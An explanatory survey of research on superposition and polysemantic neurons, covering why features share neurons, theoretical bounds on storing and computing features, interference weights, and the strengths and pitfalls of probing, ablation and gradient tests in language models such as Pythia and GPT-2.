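Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that has to predict Σ vᵢxᵢ², a weighted sum of squared features, with fewer squaring neurons than features. The features are independent, with mean zero and variance one, and vᵢ is the importance of feature i. If the features' kurtosis k is above 3, a feature gets a full dimension when vᵢ is above a threshold t, gets nothing when vᵢ is below 2t/(k − 1), and shares dimensions with other features in between. The threshold t depends on how scarce dimensions are. Features like the +1 or −1 ones in the previous section have kurtosis 1/p, where p is the fraction of inputs on which each is present. When p is 10 per cent, features with importance between 0.22t and t share dimensions. When p is 1 per cent, the range is 0.02t to t.

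Scherlis and colleagues' account of capacity explains which features get a dimension, but not why that dimension should line up with a single neuron. Their model adds up the squares of its neurons' values. This sum is the squared length of the hidden vector, so rotating the vector doesn't change it. The account therefore needs a nonlinearity like the ReLU to explain why features line up with neurons. The paper mentions rotated features as a separate cause of polysemantic neurons but sets them aside.

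### Mixing by chance

All of this assumes that neurons are scarce. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues argue that neurons can become polysemantic by accident even when there are plenty. They first made the argument in a 2023 research report, *Incidental polysemanticity*.

Before training, the weights are random, and each feature is by chance slightly better matched to one neuron than to the others. If something in training favours sparse activations, this difference grows until only that neuron represents the feature. Two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, may start out best matched to the same neuron, which then ends up representing both.

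The researchers demonstrated this in a network with n features, m neurons (m ≥ n), and an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute activations to the loss. The pull towards representing a feature strengthens each of its weights in proportion to the weight's size, while the penalty shrinks all weights at the same rate regardless of size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones vanish, until the feature has only one left. If two features reach the same neuron with the same sign, they interfere, and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. If their signs are opposite, the output ReLU separates them, and the neuron keeps representing both.

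Any two features have a 1/m chance of starting with the same best neuron, and half of these collisions have opposite signs. With about n²/2 pairs, the expected number of polysemantic neurons is roughly

n²/4m.

For 256 features, the formula gives an expected 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Trained networks across this range followed the formula fairly closely. The expected number falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,000 neurons.

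Every input in the training data contains exactly one feature, so two features that share a neuron by accident never cause an error. A commenter on the report predicted that this mixing would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that the effect was worth measuring.

### Mixing that saves activation

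Besides scarcity and chance, whether neurons mix variables can depend on which of the variables' extreme values occur together. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) reports this for networks whose activations cannot be negative and whose training penalises large activations and weights.

Suppose two uncorrelated variables each range from −1 to 1 with an average of zero. Two separate neurons each need a bias of 1 to stay non-negative, which adds 1² + 1² = 2 to the average squared activation. If both variables can be −1 at once, a single neuron that responds to their sum needs a bias of 2, which adds 4, so separate neurons are more efficient. But if the sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a bias of only 1.2, which adds 1.44, and it becomes the more efficient choice. In one experiment, removing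 a single data point at a corner of the range switched the best solution from separate neurons to mixed ones.

Dorrell and colleagues saw the same tendency in a nonlinear network trained to identify which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in that region it was. When the two answers were independent, each hidden neuron specialised in one of them. Removing the corner combinations of answers made the neurons mix the two, while removing the diagonal combinations did not. Without the non-negativity constraint and the penalties, the neurons did not specialise even when the answers were independent. A nonlinearity distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions, but how strongly features align with those axes also depends on the training objective.

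Rare features that occur independently meet the condition for pure neurons, because each is often absent when the other is at full strength. This kind of mixing is more likely for variables that are always present and whose extremes are linked.

### Telling need from accident

The most direct way to test whether neurons need to hold several features is to retrain the network at the same size and see whether a version with less mixing does as well. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) did this in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. Their network had to recover 512 features that a fixed random projection had compressed into 64 numbers, much as an MLP has to read features from a residual stream that holds more features than dimensions. With 1,024 neurons, changing only the learning rate produced networks with the same loss but very different numbers of monosemantic neurons, which respond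 to a single feature. In the most monosemantic of these networks, 503 features had exactly one such neuron each, so much of the mixing in the others was avoidable.

Starting the neurons with negative biases made training reach clean solutions more reliably and helped separate the two causes. With 256 to 512 neurons, the cleaner networks had slightly higher loss, which suggests that some mixing was useful. Above 512, when neurons outnumbered features, the cleaner networks had slightly lower loss. Cleaner networks also had lower loss on an absolute-value task.

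Even the cleanest networks had about 65 polysemantic neurons, close to the number of input dimensions. Jermyn and colleagues found that these neurons jointly compute a roughly linear correction to the outputs, so they serve a purpose even though the network has plenty of neurons. Neurons also became more polysemantic as features became more common, the opposite of what Elhage and colleagues found. Almost none were monosemantic once an average input contained about 128 features, twice the number of input dimensions. The inputs are already compressed, and the network cannot recover the features exactly when so many are present.

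Widening the layer also helps distinguish the causes of mixing. Mixing caused by scarcity should disappear once there are enough neurons for every feature, whereas accidental mixing falls only in inverse proportion to the number of neurons. Mixing that saves activation should persist at any width.

Comparing networks trained from different random starts gives only limited evidence about whether a pairing is accidental. Accidental pairings should differ between runs, while pairings that result from scarcity may recur, because Elhage and colleagues found that correlations in the data strongly influence which features share. But a difference between runs does not prove that a pairing was accidental. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that independently trained networks end up with quite different neurons, even though randomly rotating a network's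 neurons harms its performance.

*Incidental polysemanticity* proposes copying a polysemantic neuron, halving the output weights of both copies, adding a little noise and continuing training, in the hope that each copy will take over one feature. This remedy could also serve as a test, because a clear fall in the loss would suggest that the network had been short of neurons. The strongest evidence for such a shortage would be the count that Shi and colleagues ask for, showing that more features can be read from a layer than it has dimensions. That count is easy only in a toy model, where the features are known. Lecomte and colleagues left open whether the finished weights alone can reveal why a neuron is polysemantic.

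### What an L1 penalty does and costs

The penalty that produces accidental mixing is also the simplest way to remove superposition. Elhage and colleagues report that adding λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + …) to the loss easily removes it from their toy models but raises the error on the task.

The penalty favours neuron axes because a direction of length one costs λ if it lies along a single neuron and 1.41λ if it is spread evenly over two. It also removes minor features altogether. Consider one feature that is either on or off, in a network with the same weights for writing and reading and no bias. If its direction has length w and lies along one neuron, then whenever the feature is present the loss is

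I(1 − w²)² + λw,

where I is its importance. Dropping the feature costs I. Some positive w does better only if I is greater than about 0.92λ. A feature spread evenly over two neurons has to be more important than about 1.3λ. Even the features that survive become weaker, because the best w is below 1.

When a model is at its lowest loss, slightly changing the amount of superposition barely affects the error, so a mild penalty should be able to reduce superposition a little without making the model much worse. Elhage and colleagues expected larger reductions to substantially worsen language models, because so many of the models' features seem to be rare. They thought mixture-of-experts models might avoid part of this problem.

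Jermyn and colleagues compared their negative starting biases with penalties of several strengths. Too strong a penalty hurt performance, and too weak a penalty left more neurons polysemantic. The networks with negative starting biases had as many neurons holding one feature as the best penalised network, and a slightly lower loss. The biases steer training towards a different solution of the same problem, whereas the penalty changes the problem. Neither method guarantees one feature per neuron, and the penalty can lock two features onto the same neuron if they start there.

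## Can a network compute with more features than it has neurons?

Computing a new feature, such as whether a text is both French and about cooking, is harder than storing existing ones, because the neurons' inputs already contain interference. The absolute-value networks computed more features than they had neurons, but they were tiny. Since 2024, several groups have worked out how many features a network can in principle compute with a given number of neurons.

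### Reading features back

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two assumptions that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation is the usual assumption that features add up along fixed directions. Linear accessibility means that a dot product with a fixed probe vector recovers each feature's value. Features can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible.

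Suppose a layer of width d stores m features, at most k of them nonzero at once, and a decoder must recover each feature's value to within ε for every possible combination. If the decoder can use any algorithm, a width of about k log(m/k) is enough, by compressed sensing. If it can only take dot products, a width of about k² log m is enough, and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary. Both dot-product bounds omit constants that depend on ε, and the lower bound requires m to be larger than 5k³/ε².

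The k² appears because interference from active features can add up. To keep the total error within ε when k active features all push a reading in the same direction, each can contribute at most ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow with k². Garg and colleagues prove that choosing the directions more carefully barely helps. In a layer that is too narrow, some probe always overlaps too much with k features, all with the same sign, so an input containing those features gives a wrong reading.

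The largest SAE in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), trained on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, had 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. For 34 million features, with k = 100 and constants left out, an unrestricted decoder needs a width of about 1,300, while a decoder that uses only dot products needs between 28,000 and 170,000.

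Neurons are much closer to the restricted decoder. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and a nonlinearity to the dot product does not significantly increase the number of features a layer can hold. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) points out that larger activations do not help either, because they magnify signal and interference by the same factor.

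Typical inputs need less width than these worst-case guarantees require, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) puts the interference on one reading at about √(k/d). With k = 100 active features and d = 10,000 dimensions, the interference is about 0.1, compared with a signal of 1. Even so, if the errors are roughly normally distributed, about ten of the 34 million features would read above 0.5 on any given input despite being absent.

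### Computing every pair with shared neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction for a task that Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni introduced earlier. The layer receives m features, each either on or off, with at most k on at once, and has to compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. For 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs.

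A single ReLU neuron can compute one AND exactly, as ReLU(a + b − 1), so the obvious solution uses one neuron per pair. The construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with each feature included with probability p. Every connection has weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron therefore outputs zero if at most one of its features is on, and otherwise one less than the number that are on. To read the AND of a and b, one averages the outputs of the neurons connected to both.

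Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and p is 0.05. Each neuron receives input from about 50 of the 1,000 features, which make 1,225 pairs. Any pair of features shares about 25 neurons. If five features are on, the average readings are as follows.

| State of a and b | Other features on | Correct output | Average reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 3 | 1 | 1.15 |
| One on | 4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Both off | 5 | 0 | 0.02 |

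The errors come from other active features that are in the same subsets. When only one of the pair is on, one such feature is enough to activate the neuron, so the average error is p times the number of other active features. When both are off, it takes two such features to activate the neuron, which is much rarer.

A smaller p would reduce these errors, but each pair would then share fewer neurons (about p²d), and averaging over fewer neurons gives noisier readings. If the number of shared neurons stays fixed as the layer widens, p and the error both shrink in proportion to 1/√d. Quadrupling the number of neurons therefore halves the average error, while doubling the number of active features roughly doubles it. Hänni and colleagues need a guarantee for every pair on every allowed input, so their error bound grows faster, as k² log² m/√d when at least one feature in the pair is active.

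With the number of active features fixed, the guarantee requires about log⁸ m/ε² neurons, which grows far more slowly than the number of pairs. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸ m is about 25 billion for a million features. One neuron per pair would take 500 billion. But an error of 0.1 raises the guarantee's requirement to about 2.5 trillion neurons, so there is no guaranteed saving for a million features. The construction may still work with far fewer neurons than its proof requires.

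The task is harder when the inputs are also in superposition, as they are when an MLP reads from the residual stream. Each neuron receives a little interference from every feature in its subset, including absent ones. If each reading is off by 0.1 and the errors are independent, a neuron that reads 50 features has a total error of about 0.7. Hänni and colleagues prove that a single layer can still compute all the pairs, with a width that grows roughly as √m/ε².

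They also show that the AND of every pair of features can be read from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. To read the AND of a and b, one adds up the activations of neurons whose weights on a and b have the same sign and subtracts the activations of those whose weights have opposite signs. If only a is on, the two groups have the same average activation and cancel. If both are on, weights of the same sign reinforce each other, and the difference is positive. So finding "French and about cooking" in a layer's activations with a probe is weak evidence that training put it there or that later layers use it.

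### How few neurons are enough?

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that computing with features takes far more neurons than storing them. They consider a single architecture that can compute any list of N ANDs when given the right weights, so the weights must specify the list. N outputs can appear in N! orders, so the weights need at least log₂(N!) bits, or about N log N.

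For a million ANDs, that comes to 18.5 million bits. If each weight holds 8 bits, the network needs at least 2.3 million weights. A single square weight matrix of that size has about 1,500 neurons on each side. In general, the number of neurons must grow at least as fast as √(N log N), so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, though they can store a number that grows exponentially with n.

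The bound on bits holds for any activation function, even if the network makes mistakes on a fixed fraction, below half, of the specified inputs. Converting it into a number of neurons requires fixing the number of layers and the precision of the weights. Shi and colleagues stress that the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to realise every list, so a network built for one particular list may be smaller.

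The all-pairs construction can use fewer neurons than the bound seems to allow because it always computes the same collection of ANDs. Its weights therefore do not have to encode which ANDs to compute.

Adler and Shavit also build a network that comes close to their bound, with about √N log N neurons. For a million ANDs that is 20,000, ignoring constant factors. Features that affect few outputs go to overlapping groups of neurons reserved for those outputs, while features that affect many outputs are handled differently. The outputs are exact after rounding, and both inputs and outputs are in superposition. However, the construction assumes that at most two input features are on at once. Allowing k of them multiplies the number of neurons needed by about k2ᵏ log m, and for k = 10, k2ᵏ alone is over 10,000.

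The result suggests that estimates of how much a network can compute should count its weights as well as its neurons. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of factual memory that support this, in which language models store F facts in about F log F parameters, so facts can outnumber neurons.

Depth adds another difficulty, because every layer passes its errors to the next. Hänni and colleagues show that a threshold can separate inputs with a feature from inputs without it, for each of two features, even when no further MLP layer can make their AND separable. They therefore require readings close to 0 or 1, and follow each computing layer with a correction layer that rounds the features back towards those values. They sketch a proof that a network of width d can then imitate sparse Boolean circuits about d^1.5 wide, on all but a negligible fraction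 of inputs. The network has to be twice as deep as the circuit.

Adler and Shavit's networks use thresholding to restore exact values at each step, so they can be chained without accumulating error. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links their higher capacity, close to d², to this thresholding. Shi and colleagues doubt that exactness explains the difference in capacity, because rounding also makes approximate readings exact when their errors are below 0.5. The two results also differ in the tasks they concern and the resources counted.

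### Do small trained networks learn to do this?

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent may not find them. Shi and colleagues review a series of experiments that show how easily a trained network can appear to have learned such weights.

In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that computes 50 of them perfectly and ignores the rest. They concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

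Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found another explanation. The network's inputs passed through a random embedding with overlapping directions, and a residual connection carried them past the neurons. With f for the list of features, this made the task equivalent to fitting

y = ReLU(f) + Mf

with a plain MLP, where the matrix M contains the overlaps. The network could therefore reduce its loss by fitting Mf, a fixed linear mixture of the inputs, without computing any extra ReLUs. When the researchers set M to zero, the advantage disappeared, and it stayed away when they started from a network that had been trained with the mixture. The curves come from single training runs, and a hand-built network based on this explanation did not fully match the trained loss. But the control is strong evidence that Braun and colleagues' loss comparison did not show what they thought it did.

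Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the residual connection and the mixture. Trained on squared error, the network computed half the features and dropped the others. When they raised the errors to a power from 2.5 to 8 instead, it computed all 100 features about equally well. Higher powers penalise dropping a feature completely more heavily, relative to making smaller errors on several features. An error of 1 on one feature adds as much to the loss as errors of 0.5 on four features under squared error, but four times as much under a fourth-power loss.

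With the fourth-power loss, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Moving one feature's activation pattern onto the neurons of another feature switched the strongest output to the other feature in every pair tested. The network's loss was 28 times lower than that of the solution that drops half the features. Its outputs were too small, with an average slope of 0.81 instead of 1, but it seems to compute with shared neurons.

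The pattern resembles the random subsets of Hänni and colleagues, but training does not always produce it. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a small network trained on the all-pairs AND task. Adler and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks on smaller sets of ANDs and found signs of the reserved, overlapping groups of neurons that Adler and Shavit had proposed.

Small networks can therefore learn to compute in superposition, but whether they do depends on the loss. Language models minimise neither squared error nor its fourth power, so these experiments don't show which solution they would learn.

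### Interference weights

Superposition also complicates the connections between features. Suppose researchers have found the right features in two layers. To find out how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the other, they can multiply the weights along the path between the layers, which gives a virtual weight for every pair of features. If the path runs through a layer with fewer dimensions than features, many of these virtual weights are by-products of the overlap between features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call them interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

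The layer that stores French, code and verse in two dimensions is a small example. If the network only has to copy each feature, each feature should have a virtual weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the others. The actual weight between different features is −0.5, so three connections are intended and six are spurious. Olah and colleagues trained a network of the same kind with 100 features and 20 dimensions, in which 9,900 of the 10,000 virtual weights connect different features. When they retrained it from another random start, the intended weights were again clearly positive, but the interference weights were unrelated to those of the earlier network.

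One way to define interference weights is to compare each weight with its ideal value, the value it would have if the network's features did not have to share dimensions. Another is to remove the weight and check whether the loss rises, which would mean the weight was useful. Both take a lot of computation, because the number of virtual weights grows with the square of the number of features. Two layers with ten million features each have 100 trillion virtual weights between them.

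Interference weights can be as large as intended ones. Olah and colleagues built a toy network with 128 features in 16 dimensions and intended connections of varying strength, and found that the sizes of intended and interference weights overlapped heavily. They regard this as a possible fundamental bottleneck for whole-network circuit analysis, which tries to describe what a network does on every input. Researchers explaining a single prediction can ignore features that are inactive on that input. A description of the whole network has to cover every feature, so it includes strong connections between features that never occur together.

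Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore interference weights when studying what a model has learned to do, but they are not fully convinced. These weights do affect the model's outputs, and they may be one cause of adversarial examples.

In August 2026, Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* traced the problem in a trained one-layer transformer. The model's 2.9 million parameters expand into about 331 million virtual weights. In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the correct token after "IN" is "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" pushes the model towards "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make the prediction worse, though other paths usually outweigh it.

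The researchers then ranked the virtual weights by their estimated effect on the model's output. Removing the 70 per cent with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of a language model's loss), and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.1. A weight's size was a poor predictor of whether it helped, because helpful and harmful weights came in every size. The weights with the most effect were overwhelmingly helpful. But even after strict filtering, more helpful virtual weights remained than the original model had parameters, so the description was still very large.

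The weight from "IN" to "utions" arises because 4,096 tokens have to share 256 channels of the residual stream, and it does not pass through the MLP. The example is therefore good evidence of superposition in the residual stream, but it does not show whether MLP neurons also share features.

### The case against superposition in MLP neurons

Linsefors argues that the two places differ in well-trained models at or near full capacity. A network with spare capacity doesn't need superposition anywhere. She gives four reasons: superposition everywhere would create too much noise, the residual stream needs compression much more, error correction would probably not be worthwhile, and an analysis of trained weights found fewer working parts than neurons.

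The constructions give some support to the argument from noise. A neuron that reads 50 compressed features collects far more interference than one that reads a single feature, and a negative bias can remove most of the single-feature neuron's interference. Sharing neurons also adds errors to the output. Lucius Bushnaq and Linsefors encountered this problem in their work on circuits in superposition, which fits many small networks into a larger one. An earlier construction formed the output weights by adding up a separate piece for each small network, and Linsefors pointed out that this makes writing results back to the residual stream very noisy.

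Features can still share neurons. Hänni and colleagues, and Adler and Shavit, prove that a wide enough layer can keep the noise under control, but their proofs assume that very few features are active at once. Templeton and colleagues' SAEs suggest that Claude 3 Sonnet has hundreds of active features per token, which is well outside the range where these constructions are practical.

The residual stream's greater need for compression is easier to show. An MLP layer is usually several times wider than the residual stream, and every layer writes to the same stream. In a model with 4,000 channels and 30 layers of 14,000 neurons, 420,000 neurons write to those 4,000 channels. Even if each neuron represented only one feature, the stream might have to carry 105 features per channel.

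This shows that the residual stream needs superposition more than MLPs do, but MLPs could still benefit from it. *Compressed Computation* uses Adler and Shavit's results to argue the opposite, that networks probably face strong pressure to compute with as few neurons as possible. Linsefors's argument therefore depends largely on the third reason, the overhead of error correction.

The construction of Hänni and colleagues uses half its layers for error correction, and whether it saves neurons depends on the number of active features. According to Shi and colleagues, it needs a width of roughly n^(2/3)k² to imitate a circuit of width n with at most k active features. Without the factor of k², a network 10,000 neurons wide could imitate a circuit a million units wide, but that factor means the construction saves neurons only if the network's width is greater than k⁶, even before counting logarithmic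 factors. A width of 10,000 therefore allows no more than four active features, and for k = 10 the network would have to be more than a million neurons wide. This supports Linsefors for the best-known correction scheme, though a better scheme could change the calculation. The networks of Adler and Shavit need no separate correction layers, but the size they need also rises steeply with the number of active features.

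Her last reason comes from parameter decomposition, which splits a network's trained weight matrices into simpler components and is designed to use only a few of them on each input. VPD, a method from the interpretability company Goodfire, found fewer live components in MLPs than neurons. If an MLP layer computed many more functions than it has neurons, one would expect more components than neurons, each doing a different job.

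The component count is the only one of the four reasons that comes directly from a trained language model, but it depends on what the method treats as one component. In an example from Olah and colleagues, a network has to double two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both, so a decomposition could reasonably report one component for two features. A low count is therefore consistent with Linsefors's view, but also with a layer in which several features pass through the same weights.

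## How can one test whether a language model keeps a feature in one neuron, and what did the first tests find?

To test a language model, researchers have to guess at a feature, such as "this text is French", and look for it among hundreds of thousands of neurons. They can read the texts that activate a neuron most, train a small classifier on neuron activations, change a neuron's activation, or use gradients to estimate the effect of changing it. The first two methods show what a neuron responds to, while the last two show whether the model's output depends on that neuron. A neuron can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

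### Reading a neuron's top texts

Researchers run the model on a large body of text, record one neuron's activation on every token, and read the twenty or so excerpts where the activation is highest. If all the excerpts are in French, the neuron seems to respond to French. Researchers don't have to guess the feature in advance, and the method takes little enough compute to apply to every neuron in a model.

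Looking only at a neuron's top excerpts ignores its weaker activations. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) points out that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic at their strongest activations. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives an example from the smallest model in Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. In 16 of one neuron's top 20 excerpts from 10 billion tokens, the neuron responded to the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". But it also responds to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues) finds that crowdsourced ratings of neuron descriptions are unreliable because they usually cover only the highest-activating inputs.

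### Probing with k neurons

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property of the input from the model's activations. A k-sparse probe can use only k neurons. To look for a French neuron, researchers label texts as French or not French, find the k neurons that best separate the two groups, and test the probe on new texts. The usual measure is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where the precision P is the share of texts flagged as French that really are French, and the recall R is the share of French texts that the probe flags. An F1 score near 1 with k = 1 means that a single neuron is enough to detect the feature.

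If the probe needs several neurons, the feature may be in superposition, but there are other explanations. "Athlete" could be a union of narrower features, with separate neurons for footballers and baseball players. "Living female footballer" could be a combination of three features, being alive, being female and playing football, each with its own neuron that responds to nothing else. Researchers can recognise a union because each athlete activates only one of its neurons, but they can't use this check to recognise a combination.

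A successful probe does not show that later layers use the information, since a neuron with output weights of zero could pass perfectly.

### Changing a neuron's value

Ablation tests whether a model uses a neuron by replacing the neuron's activation, and the result depends on the replacement value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on French text and 3 on everything else, and one text in ten is French. Setting it to zero, a value it never normally has, can damage the model's predictions on all text, because later layers may rely on the constant 3. Setting it to its average, 3.2, hardly affects other text but removes the difference between French and the rest. Researchers can also run the model on an English text and set the neuron to its French value, 5. If the neuron controls whether the model treats text as French, the model's predictions should shift towards French words.

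*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) describes a swap test for a neuron that supposedly represents years. The model completes "The year after 2023 is", but the neuron's activation is replaced with the one it has when a different word takes the place of 2023. If the neuron represents the year, the model should give the same answer as it does for the other prompt.

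Ablation can miss a neuron's role when several pathways are each sufficient for the same behaviour, because removing one changes nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this as overdetermination. Averages can also hide effects, as in the quiz about a thousand towns, where losing one neuron barely changes the score.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

Ablating neurons one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each, and the largest Pythia model in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* has 524,288 of them. Gradient-based attribution is much faster. If a neuron's activation is a and its replacement value is a₀, then

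change in loss ≈ (a₀ − a) × ∂L/∂a,

where ∂L/∂a is the rate at which the loss L changes with the activation. One forward and one backward pass through the model give this estimate for every neuron on a given text.

The formula is accurate for small changes, but ablation often makes a large one, and the loss may not change at a steady rate between a₀ and a. Averaging the gradient over several points in that range can reduce the error. Even an accurate estimate has the same limits as the ablation it approximates.

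### Ten copies of one signal

Suppose a model copies the signal "this text is French" into ten neurons. Each is 1 on French text and 0 on other text. A later layer adds them up and caps the total at 1:

reading = min(1, a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₀).

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the top texts of one neuron | All are French |
| Train a one-neuron probe | F1 score of 1 |
| Zero one neuron on a French text | Reading stays at 1 |
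| Zero all ten neurons on a French text | Reading falls from 1 to 0 |
| Swap one neuron's French value into an English text | Reading rises from 0 to 1 |
| Take the gradient on a French text | 0 for every neuron |
| Average the gradient from zero up to the full activations | 0.1 for each neuron |

All of these results are correct. Any one of the neurons is enough to produce the reading, but the model doesn't depend on any particular one. Someone who used only the probe might conclude that the feature sits in a single neuron, and someone who only zeroed neurons one by one might conclude that none of them matters.

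The ordinary gradient is zero because the total, 10, is so far above the cap that small changes have no effect. As all ten activations rise together from zero, the reading increases only during the first tenth of the way, so the averaged gradient is 0.1. If the later layer averaged the ten neurons instead of capping their sum, zeroing one would lower the reading by 10 per cent, and the ordinary gradient would also be 0.1.

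If ten neurons all represent the same feature, zeroing them in groups reveals the redundancy, but only if researchers know which neurons to group. Ten neurons form 45 pairs, while the 524,288 neurons in the largest Pythia model form about 137 billion. This example involves no superposition, because the ten neurons represent only one feature.

### Controls against false positives

Tests can also give positive results when there is nothing to find, so researchers repeat them on random directions, random networks and different data.

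A random direction mixes all the neurons in a layer with random weights. If it predicts a feature as well as the best neuron does, the layer contains the feature, but that neuron has no special role in representing it. *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applied this control to automated descriptions. SAE-style entries scored higher than both neurons and random directions. Counting weak activations as zero did not noticeably help the random directions.

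Randomly chosen neurons serve a similar purpose. Huang and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a text matched a given description. A single neuron chosen for its description reached an F1 score of 0.60, compared with 0.29 for a random neuron. With 16 neurons, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69. A successful 16-neuron probe is therefore weak evidence that those particular neurons represent the feature, because 16 random neurons do almost as well.

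Random networks test whether a result has anything to do with training. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to photographs of people in a dead salmon. Its equivalent for language models used BERT, an older model from Google. Probes on whole layers predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the researchers compared them with probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. They calculated

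p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks).

Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. A random network can pass because its vectors still depend on the words of the review, so "awful" produces a different vector from "wonderful". The probe's success is therefore not evidence that BERT learned to compute sentiment, though trained BERT may still contain information about it. Gradient methods can fail in a similar way. Their maps of which parts of an image mattered to a network sometimes still look plausible after the network's weights are randomised.

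Testing a neuron on a different dataset shows whether it responds to the feature itself or to something that accompanies it. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a neuron that detected titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, although less than half of its activations were on these titles and the rest were on section titles. Such a gap can arise because test sets contain far more examples of a feature than ordinary text does. If a neuron responds to every title token and to 1 per cent of other tokens, its precision is 99 per cent on a test set where half the tokens belong to titles, but only 9 per cent on text where one token in a thousand does.

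### Single neurons for French, shared neurons for phrases

For *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a team led by Wes Gurnee trained sparse probes on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested more than 100 features, including languages, programming languages, parts of speech and facts about people.

Some features seemed to have neurons of their own, mostly in the middle layers. The team found single neurons for French text, for patent documents and for code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron responded to it only in Go code. In the smallest model, setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by an average of 8 per cent and barely changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, the increase on French text was only 0.2 per cent.

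The neuron in the larger model may be just as clean despite its smaller effect. That model has over 40 times as many neurons, and several of them may represent French, as in the ten-copy example, or it may have split French into narrower features. The team suggested that a large model might replace one neuron for text in capitals with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting online. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but for some features the number changed little.

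In early layers, by contrast, the team probed for 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. Each probe had to distinguish the phrase from text that contained only one of its two words, and many single neurons did this almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases, which showed that they were highly polysemantic.

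Summing the activations of three of these neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else. Suppose all three activate at 1 on "social security", and each also activates at 1.5 on a different phrase that doesn't activate the other two. No single neuron's activation can identify "social security", but the sum is 3 for that phrase and 1.5 for the others. This works well for phrases because two different two-word phrases can't end at the same token, so the model never has to detect both at once.

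The team considered this the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. Two other findings supported this view. Single neurons predicted the phrases better than random directions did, which suggests that the neuron axes matter. Neurons in the first quarter of the layers also tended to have both large input weights and strongly negative biases, as a simple model of shared neurons predicts. The team did not count the features, but argued plausibly that there must be more features than neurons because text contains so many phrases and names.

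Some neurons predicted people's gender, occupation or whether they were alive, but ablating them one at a time had little effect on the model's answers. The model may have worked out the facts earlier, or other neurons may have compensated. The team also looked for a single neuron that detects false statements and found none. Probes for false statements kept improving as they were given more neurons, up to about 1,024, where they reached 90 per cent accuracy.

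### Automated explanations of GPT-2's neurons

Reading the texts that most activate a neuron is slow by hand, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 instead. GPT-4 read excerpts that activated a neuron, wrote a short explanation, and then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other excerpts. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

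Researchers at OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 model. They reported that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. A score may be low because the neuron is polysemantic, because it represents a single concept that people have no word for, or because GPT-4 wrote a bad explanation. Humans wrote better ones than GPT-4, and scores rose when more capable models wrote the explanations.

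High scores were not reliable either. Huang and colleagues checked 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons were active on 64 per cent of the texts that matched their explanations, and 50 per cent of the texts that activated them matched. A neuron that supposedly responded to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another.

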